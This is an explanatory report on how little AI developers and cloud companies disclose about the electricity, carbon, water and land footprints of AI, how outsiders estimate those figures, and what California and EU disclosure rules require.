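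SpaceX disclosed even less when it went public earlier in 2026. Its filing mentioned its reliance on natural gas only under regulatory considerations, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. Raimonde and Maxwell found that SpaceX later added water scarcity as a business risk but still did not address emissions or sustainability. They saw no sign that the limited disclosure or the criticism of Colossus had hurt the share sale. OpenAI was also preparing to go public in August, and any prospectus it issued would be subject to the same rules.

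Technology companies used to volunteer more when they were preparing to go public. Before its 2019 listing, the ride-hailing company Lyft bought carbon offsets and committed to 100% renewable energy. Investors were then putting money into funds with environmental themes, which took in about $485 billion in 2021 but lost $82 billion in 2025. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has also moved to scrap its climate disclosure rules.

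### The case for disclosing, and the reasons for silence

Customers perhaps have the most practical need for developers' figures. A bank that uses Claude or ChatGPT should count the resulting emissions in its Scope 3, as OpenAI should count Microsoft's. The bank can't do this if the developer publishes nothing, even if the cloud company has measured all the electricity used. Sasha Luccioni, who co-founded the Sustainable AI Group, told Raimonde and Maxwell that many businesses want to consider sustainability when they choose AI but are "flying blind". Her group assesses leading models partly by measuring open models instead, which is a poor substitute because energy use varies so much with the model and the hardware.

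Ioannis Ioannou of the London Business School argues for disclosure because AI's potential environmental impact is larger than anything "we've seen before". Mary Nichols, who used to chair the California agency that oversees the new reports, hopes that publishing the figures will put pressure on companies to clean up. Eric Masanet, who studies data-center energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made a narrower point to Marketplace that seems harder to rebut. He said nobody can test the industry's promise that AI will cut more emissions elsewhere in the economy than its data centers add while the data on those centers' emissions is missing.

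Anthropic says in its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct. This gives its critics a further argument, because people who live beside its gas engines seem to be among those affected. Greenpeace's charge that Anthropic was inviting investors to help throw the planet into a "climate furnace" is much less useful, because no one can test it without the missing figures.

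Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have defended keeping its emissions private. Their spokespeople told Bloomberg, in effect, that the work is under way. Others have offered reasons that may better explain the delay. Maura Hodge, who leads sustainability work at the accounting firm KPMG in the United States, said "there's not a standardized way to measure those emissions yet", referring to emissions from training models and making AI hardware. Todd Cort of the Yale School of Management said a company has little incentive to discuss a risk if the law doesn't require it to and shareholders aren't asking.

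A company can report its total emissions without separating training from everyday use, though Hodge is right that published studies disagree over how to allocate emissions from training and hardware. To calculate the emissions from electricity, which are probably the larger part, a developer needs only its landlords' meter readings and each grid's emissions rate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already give cloud customers tools that estimate the emissions from the services they buy. The Allen Institute, which has far less money than OpenAI, published the carbon emissions and water use of its experiments and failed runs, and stated its assumptions where it had to guess.

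Commercial secrecy could be another reason, since a rival could use an electricity total to estimate how much computing a developer has. But Anthropic has just told investors, and therefore its rivals, how many billions of dollars it has committed to spend on computing, which weakens the argument for secrecy.

Cort's explanation fits American investors better than investors elsewhere. Kristin Hull of Nia Impact Capital told Raimonde and Maxwell that Europeans "have not stopped or slowed down" in asking about emissions. Even in the United States, about a quarter of shareholders at the big technology companies have recently voted for better climate disclosure. Anthropic now has public shareholders who can ask about its emissions too.

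## What remains undisclosed, and can outsiders estimate it?

None of the large cloud companies reports the electricity, water or emissions of its AI separately from those of its other computing. Eric Masanet said in Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) that the tech industry's sustainability reports have "no line item for AI". He is trying to estimate AI's carbon emissions indirectly, but researchers can't always tell whether a data center is running AI or streaming films.

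### The main gaps

| Missing figure | Closest thing a company has published |
|---|---|
| AI's share of electricity, water and emissions | Google's energy, carbon and water per Gemini prompt |
| Number of AI requests, by type | Growth in the number of users |
| Split between training and everyday use | Google's split for 2022 |
| Electricity and water at rented sites | Google's emissions from cooling and lighting rented space |
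| Use by location and hour | Microsoft's yearly electricity and water at 29 locations |

De Vries-Gao notes that Google, Meta and Microsoft all name AI as a reason for their rising electricity use. Without a figure for AI's electricity use, nobody can check how much of the rise is due to AI.

A count of requests would help only if companies broke it down by type. Replacing every conventional internet search worldwide with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency's (IEA) summary of its 2026 report. But making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query, and the agency found no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post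 about the report, concludes that per-query figures reveal "less and less" about AI's overall demand.

The same post quotes the agency's finding that AI's energy consumption has "already shifted decisively from training to inference", meaning everyday use. This shift could mean more building close to cities, because data centers tend to cluster near the people who use them, whereas a company can train a model almost anywhere. No company publishes a current split between training and inference that would let outsiders check the agency's finding.

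Microsoft's table of locations leaves out rented data centers, so people living beside one won't find it there. The company that rents it out may not report on it either. CoreWeave, for example, which rents out computers for AI, had published no environmental report when de Vries-Gao checked in October 2025.

The emissions and water use of an AI task depend on where it runs, because power grids differ. De Vries-Gao found that the grids serving the known American data centers of Apple, Google and Meta emit between 170 and 460 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Power plants on those grids consume between 0.7 and 12 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, so the same task could use about 18 times as much water in one place as in another. The time of day also matters, since a solar-heavy grid may burn gas after dark. Google must already compare its supply and demand hour by hour to calculate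 its carbon-free share, but it appears to publish only the yearly results.

### Which cloud company discloses the most

De Vries-Gao compared the disclosures of 11 large buyers of AI hardware on five measures: electricity, location-based Scope 2 emissions, market-based Scope 2 emissions, on-site water and indirect water. For each measure, De Vries-Gao recorded whether the company gave separate figures for the whole company, all its data centers, individual data centers and AI alone, which makes 20 possible figures per company.

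By October 2025, Meta had published at least 12 of the 20, Apple 8, Google 7, Microsoft 4 and Amazon 2, not counting ratios such as WUE. None of the 11 companies had published any of the figures for AI alone.

In July 2026, after Google, Microsoft and Amazon had released new reports, de Vries-Gao ranked those three and Meta on transparency for Axios. Meta came first, Google and Microsoft were in a "toss-up" for second, and Amazon came last. Microsoft had just published its table of locations, which de Vries-Gao called a significant improvement. Amazon still disclosed the fewest measures and gave no electricity total. Meta was ranked on its 2025 report because its 2026 report wasn't out yet.

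Ranking the four companies by environmental performance instead of transparency would give quite a different order. Amazon reports the best water efficiency, while Google would come last on de Vries-Gao's calculation. Google and Meta report the best energy efficiency. De Vries-Gao could calculate Google's poor water result only because Google publishes the necessary totals. The transparency ranking therefore doesn't show which companies are greenest, and combining it with a performance ranking would give companies a reason to hide their worst numbers.

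### How many models come with environmental figures

Disclosure for individual AI models has mostly declined since 2022. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. It counted a disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, even as an estimate, and as indirect if the developer released the model or details of its training computation, which lets outsiders make their own estimate.

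No developer made a direct disclosure before 2019. The share of new models that came with a direct disclosure peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell sharply as more models became commercial products. By early 2025, most new notable models had neither kind of disclosure.

Disclosure is worse when models are weighted by use. Luccioni and colleagues examined the 20 most-used models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. Models with no disclosure handled 84% of the tokens, those with indirect disclosure handled 14%, and the only model with direct disclosure, one of Meta's Llama models, handled 2%. These shares exclude use of ChatGPT's own website and app. OpenAI hadn't yet published even Altman's per-query figure, so the undisclosed share of all AI use was probably higher.

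*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information about their main model. Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers gathered public information on the other six with help from an AI agent. Ten of the 13, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, disclosed none of the key environmental information. IBM and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, disclosed how much energy and water they used in training, and Meta disclosed its training emissions.

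A company can score zero on the index's environmental questions even if it has published something about AI's footprint, because the questions cover only the final training run of one model per company. Mistral got no credit for its life-cycle study, which concerned a different model, and Google got none for its per-prompt figure.

Two surveys suggest that developers of open models don't disclose much more. *Position* (2026), a paper about open models and the versions others derive from them, checked ten releases on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. One reported energy use and none reported water. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) notes that the site has had a standard field for training emissions since 2022, but fewer than 0.2% of entries have it filled in. Many entries are copies or reformatted versions that needed no new training, so that percentage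 makes disclosure look somewhat worse than it is.

### What fills the gap

When companies publish nothing, weak estimates can spread widely. For years, many articles reported that a ChatGPT request used about 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced this to a 2023 interview with John Hennessy, who chaired Google's parent company and had no connection to OpenAI. He said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. The 3 Wh figure came from taking the 0.3 Wh per search that Google had published in 2009 and multiplying it by ten.

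Of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison, which the journalists had no way to verify. Only 5 of the 100 explicitly called for caution or more transparency.

More careful outsiders use three main methods, often together.

#### Counting chips

Researchers can estimate how many AI chips manufacturers have made, then multiply by the power each one draws. A million chips rated at 700 watts would use 6.1 TWh if they ran at full power all year. Morrison and colleagues' results imply a rate of 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour, including servers and cooling. At that rate, the same chips would use 11.8 TWh over the year.

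For DeepSeek's V3 model, this choice changes the energy estimate by a factor of about three and a half. *Position* takes the 2.79 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported, assumes that each chip drew half of its rated 700 watts, and adds 10% for overhead, which gives about 1.1 GWh. Applying the higher rate to the same GPU-hours gives 3.8 GWh. The lower estimate is probably too low because it has no separate allowance for the rest of the server.

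Wang and colleagues used a similar method to estimate training emissions for 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face. Where a developer hadn't reported emissions or energy, they worked from the amount of computation:

emissions = (calculations needed ÷ chip's speed) × chip's rated power × PUE × allowance for restarts × grid's emissions rate

The formula doesn't include the number of chips, because twice as many chips would finish in half the time. It also leaves out how busy the chips were, because it assumes that a chip working at half speed draws half the power. But chips also use power while they wait, so the formula may underestimate emissions unless the allowance for restarts makes up the difference.

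The estimated total, which excludes closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, is about 60,000 metric tons of CO₂e, give or take 24,000. Meta reported 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 models, nearly a fifth of that, so a few large models probably account for much of the total.

#### Grid, permit and satellite records

Outsiders who know how much electricity a data center uses can estimate its indirect emissions and water use from those of the local grid. De Vries-Gao tested this on Meta, which publishes electricity use for each site. The American sites examined used 69% of Meta's electricity in 2023, and their estimated indirect water use was 67% of the total Meta reported. The close match suggests that the method works well when a company publishes electricity use by site.

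For sites with no published figures, researchers can use permits and satellite images. The IEA uses satellites to track AI data centers and the gas plants built beside them. These sources show a site's size but not how much of its capacity is in use. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. A 933-megawatt plant, the size planned for the Goodnight campus in Texas, might therefore meet demand of only about 550 to 720 megawatts if it were the site's only source of power.

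#### Company averages

The third method fills in missing figures with averages. Google publishes water consumption for each data center but not electricity use, so de Vries-Gao estimated electricity use by assuming that every site consumed Google's average of 1.04 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. The resulting estimate of 2023 emissions from Google's American data centers, 7.2 million tons, was close to the 6.9 million tons that Google reported for North America.

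Company averages are reasonable for estimating a company's total, but they are a poor way to tell residents what a nearby data center uses. Microsoft publishes both electricity and water use for its Dublin data centers, so the method can be tested there. The company's listed sites withdraw an average of 0.30 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Dividing Dublin's 18 million liters by that average gives an estimate of 60 GWh of electricity, but the real figure is 1,309 GWh, nearly 22 times as much. For Phoenix, the same method gives more than three times the real figure.

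### De Vries-Gao's estimate of AI's footprint

De Vries-Gao combined these methods to estimate the carbon and water footprints of the world's AI systems in 2025:

1. **Power.** Earlier research by de Vries-Gao, based on how much AI hardware manufacturers could produce, put AI's power demand at 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and up to 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025.
2. **Electricity.** Running at those levels for all 8,760 hours of a year would take 82 TWh or 201 TWh.
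3. **Carbon.** The IEA's figures for 2024 imply that generating power for data centers emits an average of 396 grams per kilowatt-hour. Multiplying gives 32.6 to 79.7 million tons of carbon dioxide.
4. **Water.** American data centers run by Meta, Apple and Google had an average indirect water use of 3.4 liters per kilowatt-hour. The IEA's figures add about 0.4 liters on site. Multiplying by the total of 3.8 liters gives 312.5 to 764.6 billion liters.

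The low estimate assumes that no new AI chips came into use in 2025, and the high estimate assumes that all the chips expected by December had been running since January 1. If power demand grew steadily from the low level to the high one, it would average about 16 gigawatts, which gives 142 TWh of electricity, 56 million tons of carbon emissions and 540 billion liters of water. The carbon figure would be slightly more than New York City's yearly emissions.

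The published range probably understates the uncertainty, because it accounts only for uncertainty in the amount of power. De Vries-Gao uses a single average for carbon and another for water, even though nobody knows where most AI systems run. The carbon average is fairly well supported, since eight companies that publish both electricity use and location-based emissions average 356 grams per kilowatt-hour, about 10% less than the average De Vries-Gao uses. The water average is weaker because it comes from three companies in one country, and Google's part of it relies on the assumption that is badly wrong for Dublin. The estimate also leaves out hardware manufacturing.

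#### Comparison with the International Energy Agency

The agency estimates that all data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That is about 8% above the 448 TWh that Aczel and colleagues used. The agency expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, almost the same as its earlier projection.

Consumption at data centers that focus on AI grew much faster, by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. The trade publication Enlit gives the 2030 figure as 465 TWh, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025. That is close to the middle of de Vries-Gao's range.

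The agency's figures also support a lower number. It had estimated that AI systems used 15% of data-center electricity in 2024, and the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* put total data-center use that year at about 415 TWh, so AI's share was about 62 TWh. If that share then grew by 50%, it would have reached 93 TWh in 2025, the figure Aczel and colleagues used. Much of the gap between 93 and 155 TWh may come from different definitions, since AI-focused data centers can do other work and ordinary data centers run some AI.

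| Estimate for AI in 2025 | Electricity (TWh) | Carbon (million metric tons) | Water (billion liters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aczel and colleagues | 93 | 40 | 900 |
| de Vries-Gao, low | 82 | 33 | 313 |
| de Vries-Gao, high | 201 | 80 | 765 |
| IEA, AI-focused data centers | 155 | about 61 | about 220 |

The carbon and water figures in the last row are calculated from the agency's data, not published by the agency itself. They come from multiplying the 155 TWh by the agency's averages for data centers' emissions in 2024 and water use in 2023, per unit of electricity.

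The carbon estimates differ mainly because of electricity. The water estimates also differ in how much water they assume for each kilowatt-hour, from about 1.4 liters by the agency's figures to 10 liters in the UN University study. De Vries-Gao argues that the agency's number is too low. That number implies about 1 liter of indirect water per kilowatt-hour, while Meta reported 3.6 liters for 2023 and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 4.5 for American data centers. The criticism seems right, at least for the United States, so the 220 billion liters in the table is probably an underestimate.

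Outsiders can therefore estimate AI's worldwide carbon footprint to within a factor of two or three. Their water estimates are less certain, and they cannot divide any of these totals among Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The agency has also asked technology companies to disclose their energy consumption more systematically so that it can improve its forecasts.

### What auditors check

An accounting firm's name in a sustainability report can lead readers to think the firm checked more thoroughly than it did. Deloitte did a review of Microsoft's 2026 fact sheet, which is less thorough than an examination, the nearest equivalent to a full financial audit. In a review, accountants mostly ask questions and look for numbers that seem unusual. Deloitte also checked some of Microsoft's numbers by testing the arithmetic, comparing the figures with underlying records or observing how staff collected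 the data.

In an examination, an accountant gives an opinion on whether the figures follow the stated rules in all important respects. Deloitte did a review instead, and said only that it was "not aware of any material modifications" the figures needed. According to its report, a review provides substantially less assurance than an examination.

| Microsoft's 2026 fact sheet | Did Deloitte review it? |
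|---|---|
| Company-wide emissions, energy, water, waste and land protection, fiscal 2025 | Yes |
| Emissions by region, fiscal 2025 | Yes |
| Figures for earlier years | No |
| Progress toward goals | No |
| Electricity and water by region | No |
| Electricity and water at 29 locations | No |

Microsoft's table by location is the most useful one for people who live near a data center, but nobody outside the company has verified it, and Microsoft states clearly that Deloitte didn't review it. Some entries are estimates that Microsoft made where it lacked a bill or meter reading, though the table may still be accurate.

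Deloitte reviewed most of Microsoft's past figures when the company first published them, but not its later revisions, so Microsoft's reported trends rely partly on unreviewed figures. In its 2026 fact sheet, Microsoft recalculated its water use for every earlier year, partly because it had found volumes it hadn't previously reported. The finding that its water consumption has doubled since fiscal 2020 therefore compares a latest figure that Deloitte reviewed with a revised 2020 figure that it did not.

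Deloitte also judged some figures against rules that Microsoft wrote, including the claim of 100% "direct renewable electricity". For that claim, the review supports that Microsoft followed its own definition, but doesn't settle whether counting the renewable part of the ordinary grid mix is a good definition. Because accountants check the figures a company chooses to present, even a full examination wouldn't produce a missing figure for AI.

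### Do the reasons for withholding data hold up?

Companies and researchers have offered several reasons for the gaps in disclosure. Comparing those reasons with what rivals already publish is a fair test, but it is imperfect because companies don't all face the same risks from disclosing.

#### No common standard

Kara Hurst of Amazon told Axios that all companies building data centers should disclose their footprints, and that Amazon would "love to see one holistic interoperable standard". Without one, figures for AI are hard to compare, as the gap between Google's and Mistral's results shows. But both companies published a figure without a standard and explained how they got it.

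The argument is even weaker for Amazon's missing electricity total. The Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used set of rules for sustainability reports, already includes a line for electricity consumption, and Microsoft reports its total under those rules.

A better version of the argument is that companies struggle to separate AI from other work on shared machines, but their emissions tools for cloud customers suggest that they can partly do so. Amazon's tool, launched in April 2026, breaks emissions down by service and region, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026). Google's does the same, while Microsoft's has no separate figure for AI services such as Azure OpenAI. Amazon and Google could presumably publish a total for their AI services. That total would be a minimum, because it would leave out AI that customers run on ordinary rented cloud computers.

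#### Lack of control

Google said it left indirect water use out of its Gemini study because it "does not fully control" the water that power plants use. But a company can report this figure without controlling the plants, as it can with Scope 2 emissions, and Meta reports its indirect water use.

#### Security

Publishing some of the missing data could pose a serious security risk. The IEA notes that attackers have targeted data centers in conflict zones, and hourly electricity use for a named building could help someone work out when an attack would do the most damage. The same data could also reveal when a company was training a large model.

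Yearly totals carry much less security risk than hourly data. Meta publishes electricity use for individual data centers, and Microsoft groups its sites by city or metropolitan area, which gives residents useful information without identifying each building. A company worried about hourly data could publish it by region, months later. Security is a weak reason to withhold a worldwide total for AI.

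#### Competition

Boris Gamazaychikov, who co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*, told Axios that companies are reluctant to share much "in this competitive dynamic". He has since co-founded a firm that advises companies on AI's environmental effects, so he probably hears their reasons firsthand. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* makes a similar point about computing, which companies may see as their main advantage over rivals.

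Competition doesn't explain why Amazon withholds its total electricity use, because its competitors Google, Microsoft and Meta publish theirs. It is a stronger reason for withholding figures on training. IBM disclosed the computation, energy, water and estimated cost ($10 million) of training its Granite model, but that model is small. The index found that the companies thought to use the most computing for training were also the most secretive about it. They have more to lose than IBM if a rival can work out how much computing went into their next model.

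Even so, the index concludes that companies' own choices explain much of the variation, since businesses facing similar pressures disclose very different amounts. A yearly total for all of a company's AI would also reveal much less than the energy used to train one model, because it would combine many models and everyday use. The first company to publish a total would still tell its rivals something without learning anything in return, but that disadvantage would disappear if all companies had to publish at the same time.

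## What do laws require companies to disclose?

A law could make every company publish at once, so that none would have to go first. The main rules so far are in California and the European Union, and none of them requires a company to publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its AI. Only the EU's AI Act covers AI models separately, and under that law developers report to regulators instead of the public.

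| Rule | Who must report | What they report | Is AI separate? | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 253 | US companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | No | Yes, by design |
| EU data-center database | Data centers of at least 500 kilowatts | Energy, water, floor area, renewable power | No | Only combined totals |
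| EU data-center rating | Data centers above 500 kilowatts | Mainly energy and water efficiency, as a grade | No | Yes, expected from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models | A model's energy use | Yes | No |
| EU corporate sustainability reports | Companies with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in revenue | Carbon, water and land use, where significant | No | Yes |

All five rules deal only with disclosing information, so none would satisfy the fifth test drawn from Guterres's demand, which is a commitment to renewable power for every data center by 2030.

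### California's emissions law

California's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (2023), usually called SB 253, applies to American companies, public or private, that do business in the state and have worldwide revenue above $1 billion a year. They must report their emissions worldwide, including those of a data center in Texas or Ireland. The law doesn't apply to companies formed abroad, such as Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, unless they have an American subsidiary large enough to qualify.

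Marketplace estimated that about 2,500 companies must report, while a federal appeals court put the number at about 1,971, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The law firm Fenwick describes the threshold as revenue of more than $1 billion for two consecutive years. On that reading, a company whose revenue first passed $1 billion in its latest fiscal year would not have to report yet, which could matter for fast-growing AI developers.

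The act requires companies to follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which calls for both location-based and market-based Scope 2 figures. It also requires an independent check of Scope 1 and 2 figures, at the "limited assurance" level from 2026 and the stricter "reasonable assurance" level from 2030. Limited assurance is roughly what Deloitte gave Microsoft's fact sheet. Scope 3 reports were due to start in 2027.

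The state can fine a company up to $500,000 per reporting year for filing late or not at all. Anthropic took in that much about every four minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A large company could easily pay the fine and keep its emissions private, although the bad publicity might cost it more.

As enacted, the law called for an outside organization to run a public website showing each company's figures within 30 days of receiving them. In 2024, the California Legislature made it optional for the state to hire such an organization.

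#### The first-year allowance

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which administers the law, moved the first deadline from August 10 to November 10, 2026. It announced the change on June 24, the day after Guterres's speech, according to Sidley's *SB 253 Update* (2026). To clarify the requirements, CARB had also withdrawn its regulation from the state office that approves such rules.

CARB made a larger concession to companies that weren't yet measuring their emissions. In a notice on December 5, 2024, it had said it would accept whatever data companies already had or were collecting. In November 2025, it explained that companies collecting no data at the time of the notice could send a letter instead, according to FBM's *CARB Provides Updated Guidance on California Climate-Reporting Laws (SB 261 & SB 253)*.

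The October edition of WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) confirms that the final rules, which took effect on October 12, 2026, kept the letter option. The option applies only to the 2026 reports. CARB's guidance for the first filings, *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), treats it as a choice about enforcement, not as an interpretation of the law.

The guidance isn't entirely clear about whether a company qualifies if it was not collecting data in December 2024 but planned to. It excuses companies that were not collecting data "or" not planning to, but a company's letter has to state that it was not collecting data "and" not planning to.

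OpenAI and Anthropic had published no emissions data by then, so either might have qualified, depending on what it was measuring privately. Readers would learn from a letter only that the company hadn't been measuring its emissions. According to FBM's summary, companies would upload these letters to CARB's public docket.

The first filings from Google, Microsoft and Amazon may add little to what they already publish, because CARB accepts an existing annual report that includes Scope 1 and 2 emissions. A parent company can also file one report for its subsidiaries, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (September 2026). SpaceX could therefore combine the emissions from its AI business with those from its rockets.

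For 2026, CARB also waived the independent check and made it optional for companies to break down their emissions or explain their method. Because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not released its 2024 grid data on schedule, CARB let companies calculate their electricity emissions using the official 2023 rates, an outside group's 2024 rates built from the EPA's code, or another credible source. Two companies that used the same amount of power on the same grid could therefore report different emissions.

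SB 253 partly meets the test on carbon but doesn't cover water or land. Companies don't have to report AI emissions separately, although a complete figure from a developer that does little besides AI would come close to an AI total. For now, the law requires them to report only Scope 1 and 2 emissions. It could do best on comparability and checking, because it requires a common standard and an outside reviewer, but CARB relaxed much of this for the first year. CARB is still writing the rules on accounting methods, deadlines, assurance and formats for 2027 onward.

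### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The day before the first reports were due, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a challenge to SB 253 and a related law. The challengers, including farmers' and business associations led by the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. The court granted only part of what they wanted, as Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*.

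The court decided whether California could enforce the laws while the case continues, based largely on which side was likely to win. It did not make a final decision on whether the laws are constitutional.

American courts give governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech, such as factual statements connected with a sale or investment, than other speech. A state generally has to show that a rule on commercial speech directly advances a substantial interest, a test called intermediate scrutiny. Rules that compel most other kinds of speech have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires them to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

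#### Why the first reports survived

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. She compared the reports to "product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court noted that companies don't have to accept blame for their emissions or endorse the state's climate policy.

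The court accepted that California has a substantial interest in informing investors and reducing emissions. It relied on studies finding that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where governments required Scope 1 and 2 reports. The reduction is modest, but it gives some support to the idea behind Guterres's request, that publishing the figures can change what companies do.

The court rejected California's other argument, that the reports would prevent misleading environmental claims. The state hadn't shown that companies routinely misled people when they talked about climate change, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

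#### Why the court blocked Scope 3

The majority held that Scope 3 emissions involve "diffuse third-party conduct" and have too little to do with a company's own operations for the reports to count as commercial speech. It therefore applied strict scrutiny.

A company can calculate its Scope 3 emissions from supplier and customer data or from estimates such as industry averages. According to Morrison Foerster, the court found neither method accurate enough to justify a legal requirement when the state had less burdensome options, such as voluntary reporting or making its own estimates. The court also thought these emissions were too remotely connected to investors' decisions, and it found no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions.

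The concern about accuracy is reasonable. Microsoft, for example, estimates some of its suppliers' emissions from British averages published in 2014. But the court's reasoning applies poorly to AI developers that rent most of their computing. California can require a developer to report the emissions from powering its own servers in a rented building, which count as Scope 2. If the developer buys the same computing as a service, the emissions count as Scope 3, and California can't require it to report them. One landlord can read the meter in either case, so the emissions are no more diffuse and no harder to measure when the developer buys computing as a service.

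The court's alternatives also look weak for these companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has voluntarily reported its total emissions, and a state agency making its own estimates would lack the same data that outside researchers lack. However, the court was considering a rule for nearly 2,000 companies, most of which don't resemble an AI developer. A narrower law that covered only the metered electricity used for rented computing might have a better chance. Morrison Foerster notes that California legislators may propose new climate disclosure laws in 2027, though it doesn't predict this one.

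#### What could still change

The appeals court asked the trial court to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, California could lose the power to enforce any of the law, including the requirement to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part, and WilmerHale expects further review. A request for a larger Ninth Circuit panel to rehear the case was generally due around November 23, and the Supreme Court could also hear it.

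The same ruling blocked SB 261, a California law that would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. Those reports might have mentioned a data center's exposure to drought, but the law covers risks to the company, so it wouldn't have produced the footprints Guterres requested.

### Data-center reporting in Europe

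The EU already collects much of the local information missing from company reports. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, and rules the European Commission adopted in 2024 require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing capacity to report to a European database each year. The imaginary data center would have to report, since its computers draw about 1,100 kilowatts on average.

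The site's owner would report 12 million kWh of total energy, 10 million kWh for computing, and 8 million liters of water taken in, including how much of it was drinkable. The owner would also report the building's floor area, its use of renewable power, and any waste heat it supplied to others. The EU calculates WUE for every site by dividing all water taken in by computing energy, so this site's WUE would be 0.8 liters per kWh. Using one formula avoids the confusion between withdrawal and consumption in the companies' own figures.

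But people who live near a data center can't look up those figures, because the 2024 rules treat each site's data as confidential. The Commission publishes only combined totals for countries and the EU. Residents can learn more from Microsoft's 2026 fact sheet, which gives electricity and water figures for Dublin, than from the European database.

The database comes closest to meeting the test on local water. It also collects floor area, which is unusual, but that figure excludes the rest of the data center's site and the land under power plants. The rules don't require companies to report a carbon figure or to report AI separately. A regulator could estimate emissions from the electricity data, but the public can't do so for a particular site.

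#### A public rating

A new European rating scheme could make some information about each data center public. On September 21, 2026, the European Commission published the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The scheme grades data centers from A to G on their energy and water efficiency, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*.

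The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the scheme also covers waste-heat reuse, clean power generated on site, and whether a data center can adjust its electricity use when the grid is under strain. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinize the rules before they could enter into force. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and plans to review the scheme by the end of 2028.

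An efficiency label may help a customer choose between two data centers, but like PUE and WUE, it doesn't show a site's total electricity or water use.

The Commission is also considering minimum performance standards, but none bind companies yet. Its public consultation runs until December 14, 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a legislative proposal is planned for the second quarter of 2027.

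### Energy records under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the developers are based. General-purpose models can handle many kinds of tasks and include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers must keep technical documentation that includes each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources it used.

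The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but they must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The public has no right to see it. Companies that build products on a model receive a different set of documents, which doesn't have to include energy use. A bank that uses Claude therefore can't rely on the AI Act to get the energy figure it needs for its Scope 3 accounts.

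Developers of free, open-source models generally don't have to keep these records, unless the law treats the model as powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". The main obligations began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to document models that were already on the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than California's $500,000.

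The Act separates AI from a company's other activities better than any of the other rules, because it requires figures for each model. But those figures cover only energy use, not carbon, water or land, and developers have some freedom in how they estimate it. The choice of method can change the result more than threefold, as it does for DeepSeek's V3, so a regulator comparing two models would need to know which method each developer had used.

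### Corporate sustainability reports in Europe

EU law also requires large companies to publish sustainability reports, but far fewer companies now have to do so. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 was due to cover many companies with as few as 250 employees. In early 2026, the EU limited it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly revenue.

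These reports can cover all three scopes of carbon emissions, water use, and effects on land and wildlife. An independent accountant has to give limited assurance on them. Of the rules in the table, this one comes closest to covering the footprints Guterres named. But a company can leave out a topic it judges insignificant, and it doesn't have to report AI's footprint separately.

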